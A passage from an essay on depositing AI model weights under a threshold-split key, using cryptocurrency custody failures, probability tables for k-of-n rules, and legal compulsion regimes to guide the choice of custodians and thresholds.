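Digital money such as bitcoin or ether exists as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. The owner makes a payment by signing an instruction with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. A wallet is the account together with the keys that control it. Whoever has the private key can spend the money, so custodians divide control of the money, usually in one of two ways.

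A multisignature wallet has several signers, each of whom holds a complete private key and signs separately. The owner might register five public keys on the ledger, with a rule that every payment needs valid signatures from three of them. If one signer loses a key, the others can move the money to a new wallet with a new list of signers. The computers that keep the ledger enforce the rule by rejecting any payment with too few signatures. Anyone with the key to a ciphertext can decrypt it without passing such a check, so a deposit needs the threshold built into the key itself.

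Threshold signing divides a single key into shares like those in Shamir's scheme. Each party uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone assembling the key. Suppose the first three custodians from the earlier example, who hold the shares 60, 3 and 65 of the secret 42, want to raise a public number, 16, to the power of the secret without any of them knowing it. This time the arithmetic is modulo 389.

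1. Each custodian raises 16 to the power of its own share. The results are 180, 206 and 102.
2. The custodians publish these results and keep their shares to themselves.
3. Anyone can then cube the first result, divide by the cube of the second and multiply by the third. The answer is 25, which is 16 to the power of 42.

The exponents in the last step (3, −3 and 1) are the same multipliers that recovered the secret before. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the answer is 16 to the power of 3·60 − 3·3 + 65 = 236. Powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps, so the 236th power equals the 42nd.

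With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could recover 42 from 25 by trying all 97 powers. Real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible on ordinary computers, and their signature formulas have more steps. But most of these systems rely on the older public-key methods, so they may be affected by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

### What the known cases can and cannot tell

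| Case | How control was divided | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IACR election, 2025 | 3-of-3 | One trustee lost a key | Election rerun |
| Prime Trust, found in 2021 | Hand-held devices with engraved backups | The company lost the backups | Money inaccessible, later bankruptcy |
| StakeHound, 2021 | 3-of-4, by its own account | Two shares lost, allegedly by one firm | Lawsuits |
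| Ronin, 2022 | 5-of-9 | One company ran four of the nine | Theft |
| Bybit, 2025 | Several approvers | An altered interface hid the real transaction | Theft |
| Binance, 2026 | Signing distributed within one company | Attackers reached the signing service | Theft |

In these cases, people mislaid keys, gave too many to one party, or let someone else decide what the keys were used for. None of the failures involved breaking the underlying mathematics.

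These cases show how shared control can fail, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because wallets that work are rarely reported and no one knows how many there are. Thefts are probably overrepresented relative to losses, because a large theft on a public ledger is hard to hide, whereas a lost share can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Some of the accounts also come from companies defending themselves in court.

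### Too few spare shares

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional society for people who study encryption, held an election in autumn 2025 using Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts the votes. Three members served as trustees, and all three had to help decrypt the result. When voting closed, two uploaded their parts, but the third had lost a private key, so nobody could count the votes. The association's statement, circulated by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, describes the loss as "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

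In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain why two trustees could not decrypt the votes without the third. Each trustee creates a separate private key, and the key that decrypts the votes is the sum of the three. No one ever calculates that sum. Two trustees who pool their keys know only two of the three numbers, so the sum could still be anything. This protects voters against any two dishonest trustees, but it makes the system more fragile than one with a single key, because losing any of the three keys makes the votes impossible to decrypt.

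A good reason to choose such a fragile design is that its key-generation program is about a dozen lines long, so a knowledgeable trustee can check it on the spot. A full threshold version requires the trustees to exchange secret messages over several rounds, and Benaloh and colleagues think even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing that code during a key ceremony.

They also describe a simpler remedy, in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, so any two trustees together have all three. This turns a 3-of-3 rule into a 2-of-3 rule without any new cryptography.

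The IACR voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the trustee resigned and the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures. Two trustees can now collude to read people's votes, which the old rule was meant to prevent. The association seems to have decided that carelessness was a greater risk than collusion.

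The mistake delayed the IACR by only about a month because its members could vote again. A depositor that is still in business could recover similarly, by encrypting its working copy of the weights under a new key, but nobody can do this once the depositor is gone.

Prime Trust took much longer to discover its loss. The company held digital money for other businesses. In March 2018 it set up wallets for long-term storage, one of which it later called the 98f wallet, after the end of its address. Anyone approving a payment from this wallet needed a hand-held device. Such devices can break or disappear, so owners usually keep a backup phrase that restores access without them. Prime Trust had its phrases engraved on steel. 404 Media's *'The Wallet Event'* quotes the company's bankruptcy filing, in which it admits that it lost the engraved steel as well.

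Prime Trust moved to a new system in 2019, but Unlock Blockchain reports that the move was incomplete and that the company kept giving customers addresses belonging to the old wallet, so their money continued to go there. In December 2021 a customer asked for a large withdrawal, and the company found that it could not access the old wallet.

Prime Trust then spent about $76 million on ether to cover withdrawals. Nevada later alleged that the company had used customers' funds to buy cryptocurrency, according to *Nevada seeks to impound assets of a crypto wallet firm* (Kharif, 2023). When Prime Trust filed for bankruptcy in 2023, it still could not reach the $38.9 million in the wallet. A court ruled in 2025 that the pooled client assets belonged to the bankruptcy estate, according to Cubellis's *What Was the Prime Trust Bankruptcy?*

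Prime Trust kept key material engraved on steel, which survives most fires, but it apparently went years without checking that it still had the steel. A depositor could make the same mistake by encrypting each new model under a key it split years earlier, without checking that the custodians still have enough shares to recover the key. If they have lost too many, every model encrypted under that key is lost, including any added since, and nobody finds out until they try to recover one.

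### Shares under common control

A threshold rule counts shares, but accidents and break-ins happen to organisations, and one organisation may hold several shares.

StakeHound issued tokens that customers could trade while their ether was locked up earning a return. In June 2021 it sued Fireblocks, a digital security firm, in Tel Aviv over the loss of 38,178 ether, then worth more than $70 million. According to StakeHound's account, quoted in The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*, the withdrawal key required three of four shares, and Fireblocks had two of them. StakeHound says Fireblocks encrypted its shares, left the decryption keys out of the backup and then lost those keys, leaving only two usable shares.

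The court filing attributes the loss to human error by an employee in an unsuitable work environment, according to CoinDesk (2021), citing the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Fireblocks disputes this account, saying that the shares "were managed outside of the Fireblocks platform" and were not part of its production system (Fernau, *Stakehound Accuses Fireblocks of Losing $74M of ETH*). It also denies ever being in charge of the keys.

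If StakeHound is right about who held what, Fireblocks had two of the four shares, so an accident at that one company could defeat the 3-of-4 rule, which tolerates the loss of only one share. If Fireblocks is right, the parties had not settled who was responsible for the keys. Either way, a backup of an encrypted share is useless without the key that decrypts it. The dispute also drew in one of StakeHound's customers, the bankrupt lender Celsius, which sued it for $150 million in tokens. Blockworks' *Celsius sues StakeHound to recoup $150M MATIC, ETH and DOT* links the lost keys to 35,000 of the ether that Celsius had handed over.

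The Ronin theft of March 2022 began with the same kind of concentration of keys. Ronin is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, and users moved money between it and the larger Ethereum blockchain through a service called a bridge. Every withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approved transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them.

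Ronin's *Back to Building* reports that attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee, used that access to enter the company's systems, and reached all four of its validators. They still needed a fifth signature. In November 2021, when heavy use was straining the network, Sky Mavis had asked for help from Axie DAO, an organisation associated with Sky Mavis's game. Axie DAO ran another validator and allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended that December, according to Ronin's announcement, republished by ChainCatcher, but the permission stayed in place. The attackers used it to obtain the fifth signature and took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency.

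Because Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys, five was the only threshold that made sense. A lower one would have let Sky Mavis, or anyone who broke into it, withdraw money alone, while a higher one would have let an accident there block every withdrawal. But with a threshold of five, attackers who had Sky Mavis's four keys needed only one more signature, and they got it through a forgotten permission. If nine organisations had each held one key, the attackers would have needed to compromise five of them.

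Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine and planning to add validators, according to Fortune (2022). The higher threshold makes theft much harder, but a depositor should be wary of copying it. An 8-of-9 deposit cannot be recovered once two shares are lost, so a single fire could destroy it if one organisation held four.

### One set of software for everyone

Independent organisations can still depend on the same software. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees typically all use identical software, supplied by a single source, and press the buttons they are told to press. A corrupted program could show each trustee what they expected to see while leaking every key. Ideally, trustees would bring their own computers and write their own software, but Benaloh and colleagues know of no current deployment where this happens and do not expect it to become common.

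One suggestion is to rely more on secure hardware that can prove which program it is running, so that outside experts can review the program in advance. This would be better than having trustees who can't check anything, but everyone would then depend on the hardware's maker. Custodians of deposited model weights could check at least the last step more easily. The arithmetic that recovers a key from Shamir shares is short, so two or three custodians could each commission their own program and compare the results on a test key.

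The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 illustrates the related danger of letting one system control all the shares. *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘* (Azuma, 2026), a Chinese-language reconstruction of the theft, describes how a large exchange normally protects its keys. Hardware security modules hold the shares, so no employee can read a complete key. When the exchange's software requests a payment, a program called a policy engine checks the request against the company's rules, and the modules then produce a signature together.

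*Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) recounts Binance's preliminary findings. In June, attackers compromised an engineer's computer with a tampered software installer. In September, they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview whose coding test contained malware. They used that computer and an internal AI tool to get into two colleagues' systems, where they found credentials for deploying software. They then deployed a program that could request signatures from the company's signing service. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they drained five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

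Outside analysts had already suspected that the attackers never had the keys. Azuma points out that the attackers submitted fifty signed copies of one instruction, each with a different serial number, hoping one would match, and argues that a thief with the key would not have needed to guess. That argument seems weak, because a thief with the key would have had trouble too. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that the wallet was making payments constantly and its next serial number kept changing. Azuma's better argument is that wallets on several blockchains, with separate keys and different kinds of signature, all began paying the attackers at about the same time, which suggests that someone had taken control of a system above them all. Binance's findings support this.

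Splitting the keys worked as intended, since nobody appears to have stolen one, but Binance still lost the money. Splitting a key inside one company protects against a thief who copies a share, but not against one who can send commands to the system that uses the shares. Custodians of a deposit would be similarly vulnerable if they kept their shares on online devices that responded automatically to requests from a central coordinator.

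Splitting the key also slowed Binance's defence. The attackers had used an Ethereum feature that lets a wallet hand over control to a program, so they could keep moving money after Binance suspended withdrawals. Because the signing system was distributed, Binance had no single key that could cancel that permission at once, and it had to work out a special procedure. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first. Custodians of a deposit would face the same difficulty if they needed to replace their shares quickly, since enough of them would have to be reachable and willing to act.

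### Approvers who are deceived

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion of ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* attributes the theft to a malicious change in a user interface, which made the transaction look legitimate. The people whose approval the wallet required thought they were approving something else.

Requiring more approvers would not have helped much if all of them had relied on the same altered interface. Approvers need a way to check each request independently of the system that makes it. The funds stolen from Binance lacked even this safeguard. Donnelly explains that an exchange keeps some money in wallets that can pay out without human approval, so that customers can withdraw it quickly.

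Custodians of a deposit may be easier to deceive than the signers of a payment. A careful signer with separate software can read the amount and destination in a payment instruction, but a share contains no information about what it will be used for. An attacker could ask the existing custodians to send in their shares for a routine rehearsal, or for a resharing that replaces the Nairobi charity with a new custodian in Oslo. Either request would raise less suspicion than asking for the release of the model. Each custodian could follow the instructions correctly and still help to release it.

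### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

Digital money and model weights differ in ways that mostly make a failed deposit worse.

A signature normally authorises one payment, so stealing a large sum takes either many signatures or one very large transaction that might attract attention. Decrypting a file, by contrast, gives the recipient all of it permanently. The closest parallel is the permission that the Binance attackers obtained, although Binance was eventually able to revoke it. Once one of the fifty copies had matched, the attackers could empty the wallet without another signature, and a single transaction moved about $2.5 billion.

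Custodians can decrypt model weights jointly without assembling the key, so none of them learns it, but whoever receives the decrypted weights can still copy them. Threshold signing avoids this problem because the recipient gets only a signature, which cannot be used to make a different payment.

Thefts of digital money also leave public evidence. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that investigators followed the Binance money through 12,000 wallets. But the evidence helps only if someone looks for it. The Ronin theft was on a public ledger for six days before anyone noticed, and according to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the company found out because a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A theft of weights may leave no evidence at all. If enough dishonest custodians combine their shares on a disconnected computer and decrypt a copy of the ciphertext, the original files remain unchanged.

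Victims can recover some stolen money. Around $2.85 billion of the Binance money was frozen or intercepted within days, and the company promised to cover its customers' losses. But nobody can freeze copies of a stolen model, and compensating the depositor would not make it secret again.

Owners of digital money can also make a stolen key worthless by moving the money to a new wallet before the thief uses the key. Custodians of deposited model weights cannot do this, because old shares can still decrypt old copies of the ciphertext.

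Heffernan (2026), in *Binance*, recommends several defences for signing systems, some of which would also protect a deposit of model weights. Checking each request outside the signing system and keeping a record that reveals any later edits would work just as well for a deposit. Limiting in advance what a key can authorise would not help, because a decryption key does only one thing. Revoking permissions as soon as something looks wrong would help only before the weights were decrypted.

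Lost model weights can also be harder to replace than lost cryptocurrency. When Prime Trust lost access to its ether, it could buy more, because one unit of ether is as good as another, although doing so was ruinous. If the depositor of a model no longer exists, there may be no other copy to buy.

A deposit is easier to protect in one important respect, though. Exchanges have to make payments at all hours, and Donnelly reports that the largest wallet in the Binance theft had processed more than 31 million transactions. A deposit may go decades without anyone decrypting it, and a delay of several weeks would usually do no harm. Its custodians can therefore keep their shares offline, insist on meeting in person and take time to check who is asking and why. That would rule out an attack like the one on Binance, but the custodians, much like Prime Trust, would be storing something offline that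 nobody has a daily reason to check.

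## Choosing how many custodians and what threshold

Before splitting the key, a depositor must decide how many custodians to appoint and how many of them must act together. The depositor can calculate both numbers from guesses about how often custodians fail. These guesses will be poor, but the calculation still shows which of them affect the result.

### The chance of loss and the chance of exposure

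With *n* custodians and a threshold of *k*, the deposit is lost once at least *n* − *k* + 1 shares are gone, because fewer than *k* usable shares remain. It is exposed once at least *k* shares are in the wrong hands. Under a 4-of-7 rule, loss and exposure both happen to take four shares.

Suppose each custodian has the same chance *p* of losing its share over some period, such as the years between two checks, and the same chance *q* of having it compromised. Suppose also that one custodian's troubles have no bearing on another's. Then:

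P(loss) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

P(exposure) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

P stands for probability, and Σ means adding up the terms for each value of *i*, the number of shares that have failed. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* custodians. In the first formula, pⁱ is the chance that a given group of *i* custodians all lose their shares, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is the chance that all the others keep theirs. The second formula, also a binomial sum, does the same for compromised shares.

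For a 4-of-7 rule and a 10% chance of losing each share, the first term covers exactly four lost shares. There are 35 possible groups of four, each with a probability of 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, so the first term is 0.26%. The terms for five, six and seven lost shares bring the total to 0.27%.

A custodian that still has its share but refuses to use it counts as a loss, so *n* − *k* + 1 custodians can also block a reconstruction by refusing. Theft, defection and compelled disclosure all count as compromise.

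The next table uses a 10% chance of loss and a 5% chance of compromise for each of seven custodians. Both inputs are illustrative.

| Rule | Chance of loss | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-7 | 0.00001% | 30% |
| 2-of-7 | 0.0006% | 4.4% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.018% | 0.38% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.019% |
| 5-of-7 | 2.6% | 0.0006% |
| 6-of-7 | 15% | 0.00001% |
| 7-of-7 | 52% | under 0.00001% |

A single custodian with the same habits would lose the key 10% of the time and expose it 5% of the time. The 4-of-7 rule makes both far less likely. It also follows Shamir's recommendation of *n* = 2*k* − 1, which tolerates as many lost shares as stolen ones.

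The 2-of-7 rule is barely better than a single custodian at keeping the weights secret, and 2-of-8 is worse, with a 5.7% chance of exposure. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that every extra share gives attackers another target, so splitting a key with a low threshold can make their job easier.

### Weighing loss against release

To choose a row, the depositor has to decide how bad release would be compared with loss. Moving from 3-of-7 to 4-of-7 raises the risk of loss by 0.26 percentage points and lowers exposure by 0.36 points, so it is worth doing if release is at least 0.7 times as bad as loss. Moving from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 raises the risk of loss by 2.3 points and lowers exposure by less than 0.02 points, so it is worth doing only if release is at least 120 times as bad as loss.

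A 4-of-7 threshold is best when release is between 0.7 and 120 times as bad as loss, so the depositor needs only a rough estimate of this ratio. A model whose release would merely embarrass its maker might justify 3-of-7, and one that could help someone build a weapon might justify 5-of-7. A 6-of-7 threshold is best only when release is about 21,000 times as bad as loss.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, choose the number of keys and the threshold by minimising expected loss. They count theft and lockout as equal losses, but when the owner and a thief both have enough signatures, they assume a coin flip decides who gets the money. That assumption doesn't apply to model weights, because a thief's copy is a release whether or not the custodians can still recover theirs.

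Under the binomial formulas, better security lowers the best threshold. If loss and release are equally bad, halving each custodian's risk of compromise to 2.5% moves the best rule from 4-of-7 to 3-of-7, because there is less theft to guard against. Ray and Saraswathi find that better security calls for a higher threshold, which they admit may seem counterintuitive. They get this result from simple curves chosen to give a neat solution, and I would not expect it to carry over to a deposit.

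They also treat rules with the same ratio, such as 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, as equivalent and leave the difference between them to later research. With the inputs used here, however, the chance of exposure is 0.7% for 2-of-3 and 0.009% for 4-of-6.

### When several custodians fail together

All these figures depend on custodians failing independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single event, such as a faulty update to software they all use, disables four or more of the seven. Under the 4-of-7 rule, the chance of loss then rises from 0.27% to about 2.3% (2% plus 98% of 0.27%).

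The common event now accounts for nearly nine tenths of the risk. Choosing custodians careful enough to halve each one's own chance of loss to 5% lowers the total only to 2.0%, whereas halving the chance of the common event lowers it to 1.3%.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the event leaves enough custodians working. If it disables exactly four, a 3-of-7 deposit usually survives, and its chance of loss is 0.56%. If it disables five, the chance of loss is back to about 2%.

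The probability of exposure is even more sensitive to shared flaws, because it starts so small. A one-in-a-thousand chance that some flaw reveals four shares at once raises the 4-of-7 figure from 0.019% to 0.12%. One company running four of Ronin's nine validators created a much larger risk than that.

### Estimating the dependence

In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues measured how often failures happen together, using a year of data from tens of Google storage clusters with 1,000 to 7,000 machines each. They grouped failures that began within two minutes of one another and found that 37% belonged to a burst of two or more. If the failures had been unrelated, only about 8% would have. Some bursts followed power cuts, and others came from routine restarts and upgrades.

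Machines in one building under one operator are much more closely tied than custodians on different continents, so the 37% does not apply to custodians. Routine maintenance might still play a similar role for them. During resharing, for instance, every custodian changes its share at about the same time, using the same instructions.

Nuclear engineers turn such records into probabilities because backup pumps are little use if one fault stops them all. The alpha factor model uses past failures in groups of similar components. The alpha factor for two is the number of events that stopped exactly two components, divided by the number of all failure events in those groups. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 1.07% for one class of motor-driven pumps.

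Even an alpha factor of 1.07% makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose two pumps each fail once in a thousand attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts. With this alpha factor, at least one pump fails about 2,000 times in a million attempts, and both fail in 1.07% of those cases, or about 21 times in a million.

The figure also varies with the cause. For the same pumps, it is 3.47% for environmental causes such as fire or extreme temperature.

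Even the nuclear industry is short of data on common-cause events. Ma and colleagues count 164 at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and say that estimation may need a new method. Analysts must also decide which components to group together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment, and acknowledges that modelling uncertainty can lead to overestimates. Equipment at different reactors on one site is perhaps the nearest parallel to separate custodians, but Ma and colleagues report that a study of it is still being planned.

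Nobody has a comparable record for custodians of keys. Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, writes that studies of how often people lose or leak even a single key are "critically missing", and leaves correlated failures to future work. The 2% above is therefore only an example. A depositor can still reduce the risk, though by an unknown amount, by listing everything that four or more custodians share, such as a cloud provider, a make of security module or a funding source, and removing what it can.

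### Rules beyond a simple count

A plain threshold treats every set of four custodians alike. In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) study a more general kind of rule, which lists the combinations of credentials that are enough and never penalizes having an extra one. They prove that no useful rule of this kind is better than a different one in every situation. For example, requiring two keys instead of only the first is better if a thief has the first key, but worse if the owner has lost the second. The right rule therefore depends on how the custodians are likely to fail.

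In one of Eyal's examples, three keys that each have a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of leaking do best under a 2-of-3 rule, which fails 1.45% of the time. If the third key instead never gets lost but has a 10% chance of leaking, the best rule requires that key plus either of the others, and fails 1.22% of the time. In a deposit, an archive that never loses anything but is bad at keeping secrets could hold the required share.

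Another option is to give some custodians more than one share. In Shamir's example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque. Each executive has one, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A deposit should not let one custodian reconstruct the weights alone, and even a double share adds risk. If one organisation holds two of the seven shares under a 4-of-7 rule, the chance of loss rises from 0.27% to 0.86% and the chance of exposure from 0.019% to 0.12%. To avoid raising either risk, that organisation would need a chance of loss below about 3% and a chance of compromise below about 0.7%.

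Group rules guard against custodians who might act, or come under pressure, as a bloc. Suppose four of the seven custodians are in the European Union and three are elsewhere. Under a plain 4-of-7 rule, the four in the EU can decrypt the model alone. The depositor could instead require two custodians from each group.

To do this, the depositor splits the key into two numbers that add up to it. With the earlier key of 42 and arithmetic modulo 97, these might be 80 and 59. Someone who learns only one of the numbers learns nothing about the key. The depositor then shares 80 among the Europeans under a 2-of-4 rule and 59 among the others under a 2-of-3 rule, so even all four Europeans together can recover only the 80.

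A milder rule would allow any four custodians as long as at least one is from outside Europe. To do this, the depositor splits the 80 among all seven under a 4-of-7 rule and gives each of the three outsiders a copy of the 59. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that all four European custodians have to surrender their shares at once.

| Rule | Chance of loss | Exposure if custodians are independent | Exposure with pressure on the bloc |
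|---|---|---|---|
| Any four | 0.27% | 0.019% | 2.0% |
| Any four, at least one an outsider | 0.34% | 0.019% | 0.30% |
| Two from each group | 3.2% | 0.010% | 0.024% |

The strict rule protects best against the bloc, but the deposit is lost if two of the three outsiders fail. Adding a fourth outsider, while still requiring two from each group, cuts the chance of loss to 0.74%. None of these rules helps if all four of the bloc's shares are destroyed.

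NIST mentions a similar rule for signatures that requires one signer from each of three groups with different roles. In a deposit, changing such a rule means resharing the secret.

### How many custodians

Adding an eighth custodian to a 4-of-7 deposit can lower the chance of loss or the chance of exposure, but not both. Keeping the threshold at four reduces the chance of loss to 0.043% but doubles the chance of exposure to 0.037%. Raising the threshold to five makes exposure less likely but loss more likely. With a ninth custodian, a 5-of-9 rule lowers both chances relative to the original 4-of-7 deposit, to 0.089% for loss and 0.0033% for exposure.

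Eyal finds that having an odd number of keys matters most when a thief takes a key and the owner loses it at the same time, as when a custodian sells its share and then stops answering. With four keys and a small risk of such theft, the best rule he finds is often to accept either the fourth key with any one of the others, or the other three together. This amounts to giving the fourth key two votes, for an odd total of five.

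Having more custodians can be worthwhile even if each is less reliable. In Eyal's calculations, seven keys that each have a 3% chance of loss are about ten times safer than three that each have a 1% chance, if every key has a 1% chance of theft. But if finding nine custodians meant accepting a 7.5% chance of compromise for each instead of 5%, the 5-of-9 deposit would have a 0.023% chance of exposure, slightly higher than with the original seven.

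Each new custodian also adds coordination work. A resharing takes 42 deliveries with seven custodians, 72 with nine and 210 with fifteen. The chance that at least one share is compromised rises from 30% with seven custodians to 54% with fifteen, and the other custodians have to notice and respond to even a single breach.

The benefit of a larger group also depends on how independently its custodians fail. Going from 4-of-7 to 8-of-15 cuts the chance of loss from 0.27% to 0.003% if custodians fail separately. If either group also has a 2% chance of losing a majority to a single event, the same change only cuts the chance of loss from 2.3% to 2.0%.

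## Choosing custodians and jurisdictions

The formulas for loss and exposure don't account for differences between custodians. A bank and a university fail in different ways, and a government with no power over one may be able to jail the director of the other. A court or bankruptcy trustee can also try to obtain the deposit through any rights the depositor has kept over it, so the depositor has to choose the custodians and plan their contracts together.

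### Who might hold a share

| Custodian | How long it may last | Security | Who can put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Often centuries | Open networks, many visitors | Government and research funders |
| National library or archive | As long as the state | Good storage, uneven computer security | Its own government |
| Bank or trust company | Decades, with frequent mergers | Vaults, dual control, audits | Regulators and owners |
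| Foundation | As long as its money | Whatever it pays for | Donors and board members |
| Law firm | A generation or two | Discreet, less technical | Courts and large clients |
| Intergovernmental body | As long as its members support it | Varies | Member states |
| Rival AI laboratory | Hard to predict | Probably the best | Its own commercial interest |

These are rough judgements.

A custodian's job is mostly to keep something that nobody asks for, which national libraries already do. But a ransomware attack in October 2023 disabled much of the British Library's online service for months, so a library should keep its share in a safe, off its network. Law firms can disappear quickly. Dewey & LeBoeuf, one of the largest firms in New York, went bankrupt in 2012 after its partners left within a few months. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality also may not stop a court from obtaining a share,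 because legal privilege mainly protects advice rather than items left for safekeeping.

Intergovernmental bodies can have a legal immunity from seizure that private custodians cannot get. Under a 1946 convention, documents held by the United Nations are inviolable wherever they are, so police in countries that joined the convention may not seize them. Some other international organisations have similar immunities. Persuading such an organisation to accept a share would be difficult, and its member states could still pressure its staff.

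A rival laboratory knows how to protect weights but also has the most to gain from reading them. One rival among seven custodians does little harm under a 4-of-7 rule, but several rivals would be riskier because the same government can give orders to all of them.

A foundation created for the purpose is the only candidate whose main duty would be the deposit. It may be more useful signing the contracts and enforcing them after the depositor is gone than as a custodian. In that role it should probably hold no share, so that its only power over the key comes from its contracts.

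### Testing whether custodians are independent

Suppose a depositor keeps the five custodians from the first example (a university in Zurich, an archive in Ottawa, a law firm in Singapore, a charity in Nairobi and a bank in Montevideo) and adds a trust company in London and a library in Wellington. All seven are in different countries, but they could still depend on the same people or organizations. To check, the depositor lists who each custodian depends on in six respects and counts how often each name appears.

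| Respect | What to trace | Largest overlap in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Parent companies, and whoever appoints the board | None |
| Funding | Anyone who supplies a large part of the income | 2 (one donor supports the university and the charity) |
| Staff | People with roles at several custodians, or past jobs with the depositor | 2 |
| Software suppliers | Makers of the programs and devices that handle the share | 3 (one make of security module) |
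| Cloud provider | Where backups and email go | 4 (Zurich, Ottawa, Singapore and Nairobi) |
| Governing law | Every government that can give orders, including through a parent or supplier | 4 (through the cloud provider) |

Under a 4-of-7 rule, a name that appears four times fails the test because one event there could lose or expose the deposit. If a name appears three times, one such event plus one unrelated accident could do the same. Two is therefore a sensible limit. For other rules, the limit is the smaller of *k* − 2 and *n* − *k* − 1, which gives three for a 5-of-9 deposit.

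In this example, the four custodians that use the same cloud provider should keep their shares off its systems entirely. Encrypting the backups would also protect them from the provider, but it would create more keys that could be lost. StakeHound says it lost access to its shares this way.

The depositor should trace each name at least two steps back, since two suppliers may have the same parent company, and repeat this every year or so. It should also check how fees are paid. If the depositor pays all seven custodians annually, they share a funder, and the depositor's bankruptcy would affect them all in the same month.

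### How a state can obtain a share

Police with a warrant can search a custodian's office and take the drive or paper holding its share. Under a 4-of-7 rule they would still need three more shares, but they may well find the ciphertext in the same office.

Many governments can also order people to hand over keys. In Britain, section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* lets officials demand a key by notice when they have lawfully obtained encrypted data or are likely to. As of July 2023, officials had to have reasonable grounds to believe that the recipient had a key and that there was no other practicable way to read the data. The demand also had to be proportionate and necessary, either for a purpose such as national security, fighting crime or the country's economic well-being, or for a public authority to carry out its legal functions.

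The Act has no specific rule about secret sharing, but it defines a key to include any data whose use, "with or without other keys", gives access to the information or helps to make it readable. The London trust company would therefore probably have to comply. It could argue that one share reveals nothing by itself, but the definition seems to cover data that is useful only in combination with other keys.

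A recipient who can decrypt the data may usually hand over the readable version and keep the key. The trust company couldn't decrypt the data with a single share, so it would have to surrender the share. If it had already passed the share on, officials could require any information that would help them find the key, which might include the names of the other custodians.

The Act punishes a knowing refusal with up to two years in prison, or five if the notice is based on national security. If prosecutors show that a custodian ever had the share, the court presumes that it still does unless enough evidence puts this in doubt. A custodian that destroys an old share should therefore keep a record of doing so.

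A notice can also forbid the recipient to tell anyone about it except a legal adviser, with up to five years in prison for disobeying. There is a narrow defence if software automatically signals that a key is no longer secure and the recipient could not reasonably have prevented the signal. A custodian who messages the others by hand each month and then stops probably could not rely on this defence.

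The Act's definition of possession is a greater danger, because it includes having an immediate right to be supplied with a key. A British depositor whose contracts let it recall all seven shares on demand might therefore count as possessing them all, including the one in Montevideo.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American orders can require companies that provide communications or remote computing services to produce data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad. An American cloud company holding backups for Zurich, Ottawa, Singapore and Nairobi could receive one order covering all four. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they store, so a provider that holds only ciphertext could hand over only ciphertext.

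A custodian that keeps its share on paper in a safe is probably not a provider of this kind, but it can still receive an ordinary subpoena if it does business in the United States. American courts have used subpoenas to a foreign bank's US offices to obtain records from its branches elsewhere, which is a reason not to choose a large international bank as a custodian.

Governments also ask each other for help under treaties, so a depositor who spreads shares across close allies should treat those countries as a single bloc. The depositor could use a group rule that always requires a custodian from outside the bloc.

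### Whether a depositor can plead that it has lost control

A depositor ordered to produce the weights might reply that it can't, because foreign custodians hold the key and refuse to cooperate. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a similar argument about money in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999).

Denyse and Michael Anderson earned commissions by selling investments in television advertisements. The business was a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors are paid with money from later ones. The Andersons put their profits in a trust in the Cook Islands, with a local company, AsiaCiti, as co-trustee. Under the trust's terms, a court order was an "event of duress" that removed the Andersons as trustees and left AsiaCiti in charge.

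In April 1998 a federal judge ordered the Andersons to bring the money back to the United States. They faxed an instruction to AsiaCiti, which declared an event of duress, removed them as co-trustees and refused to return the money. The couple told the judge they could do no more. He found them in contempt and jailed them in June, and they were held for about six months.

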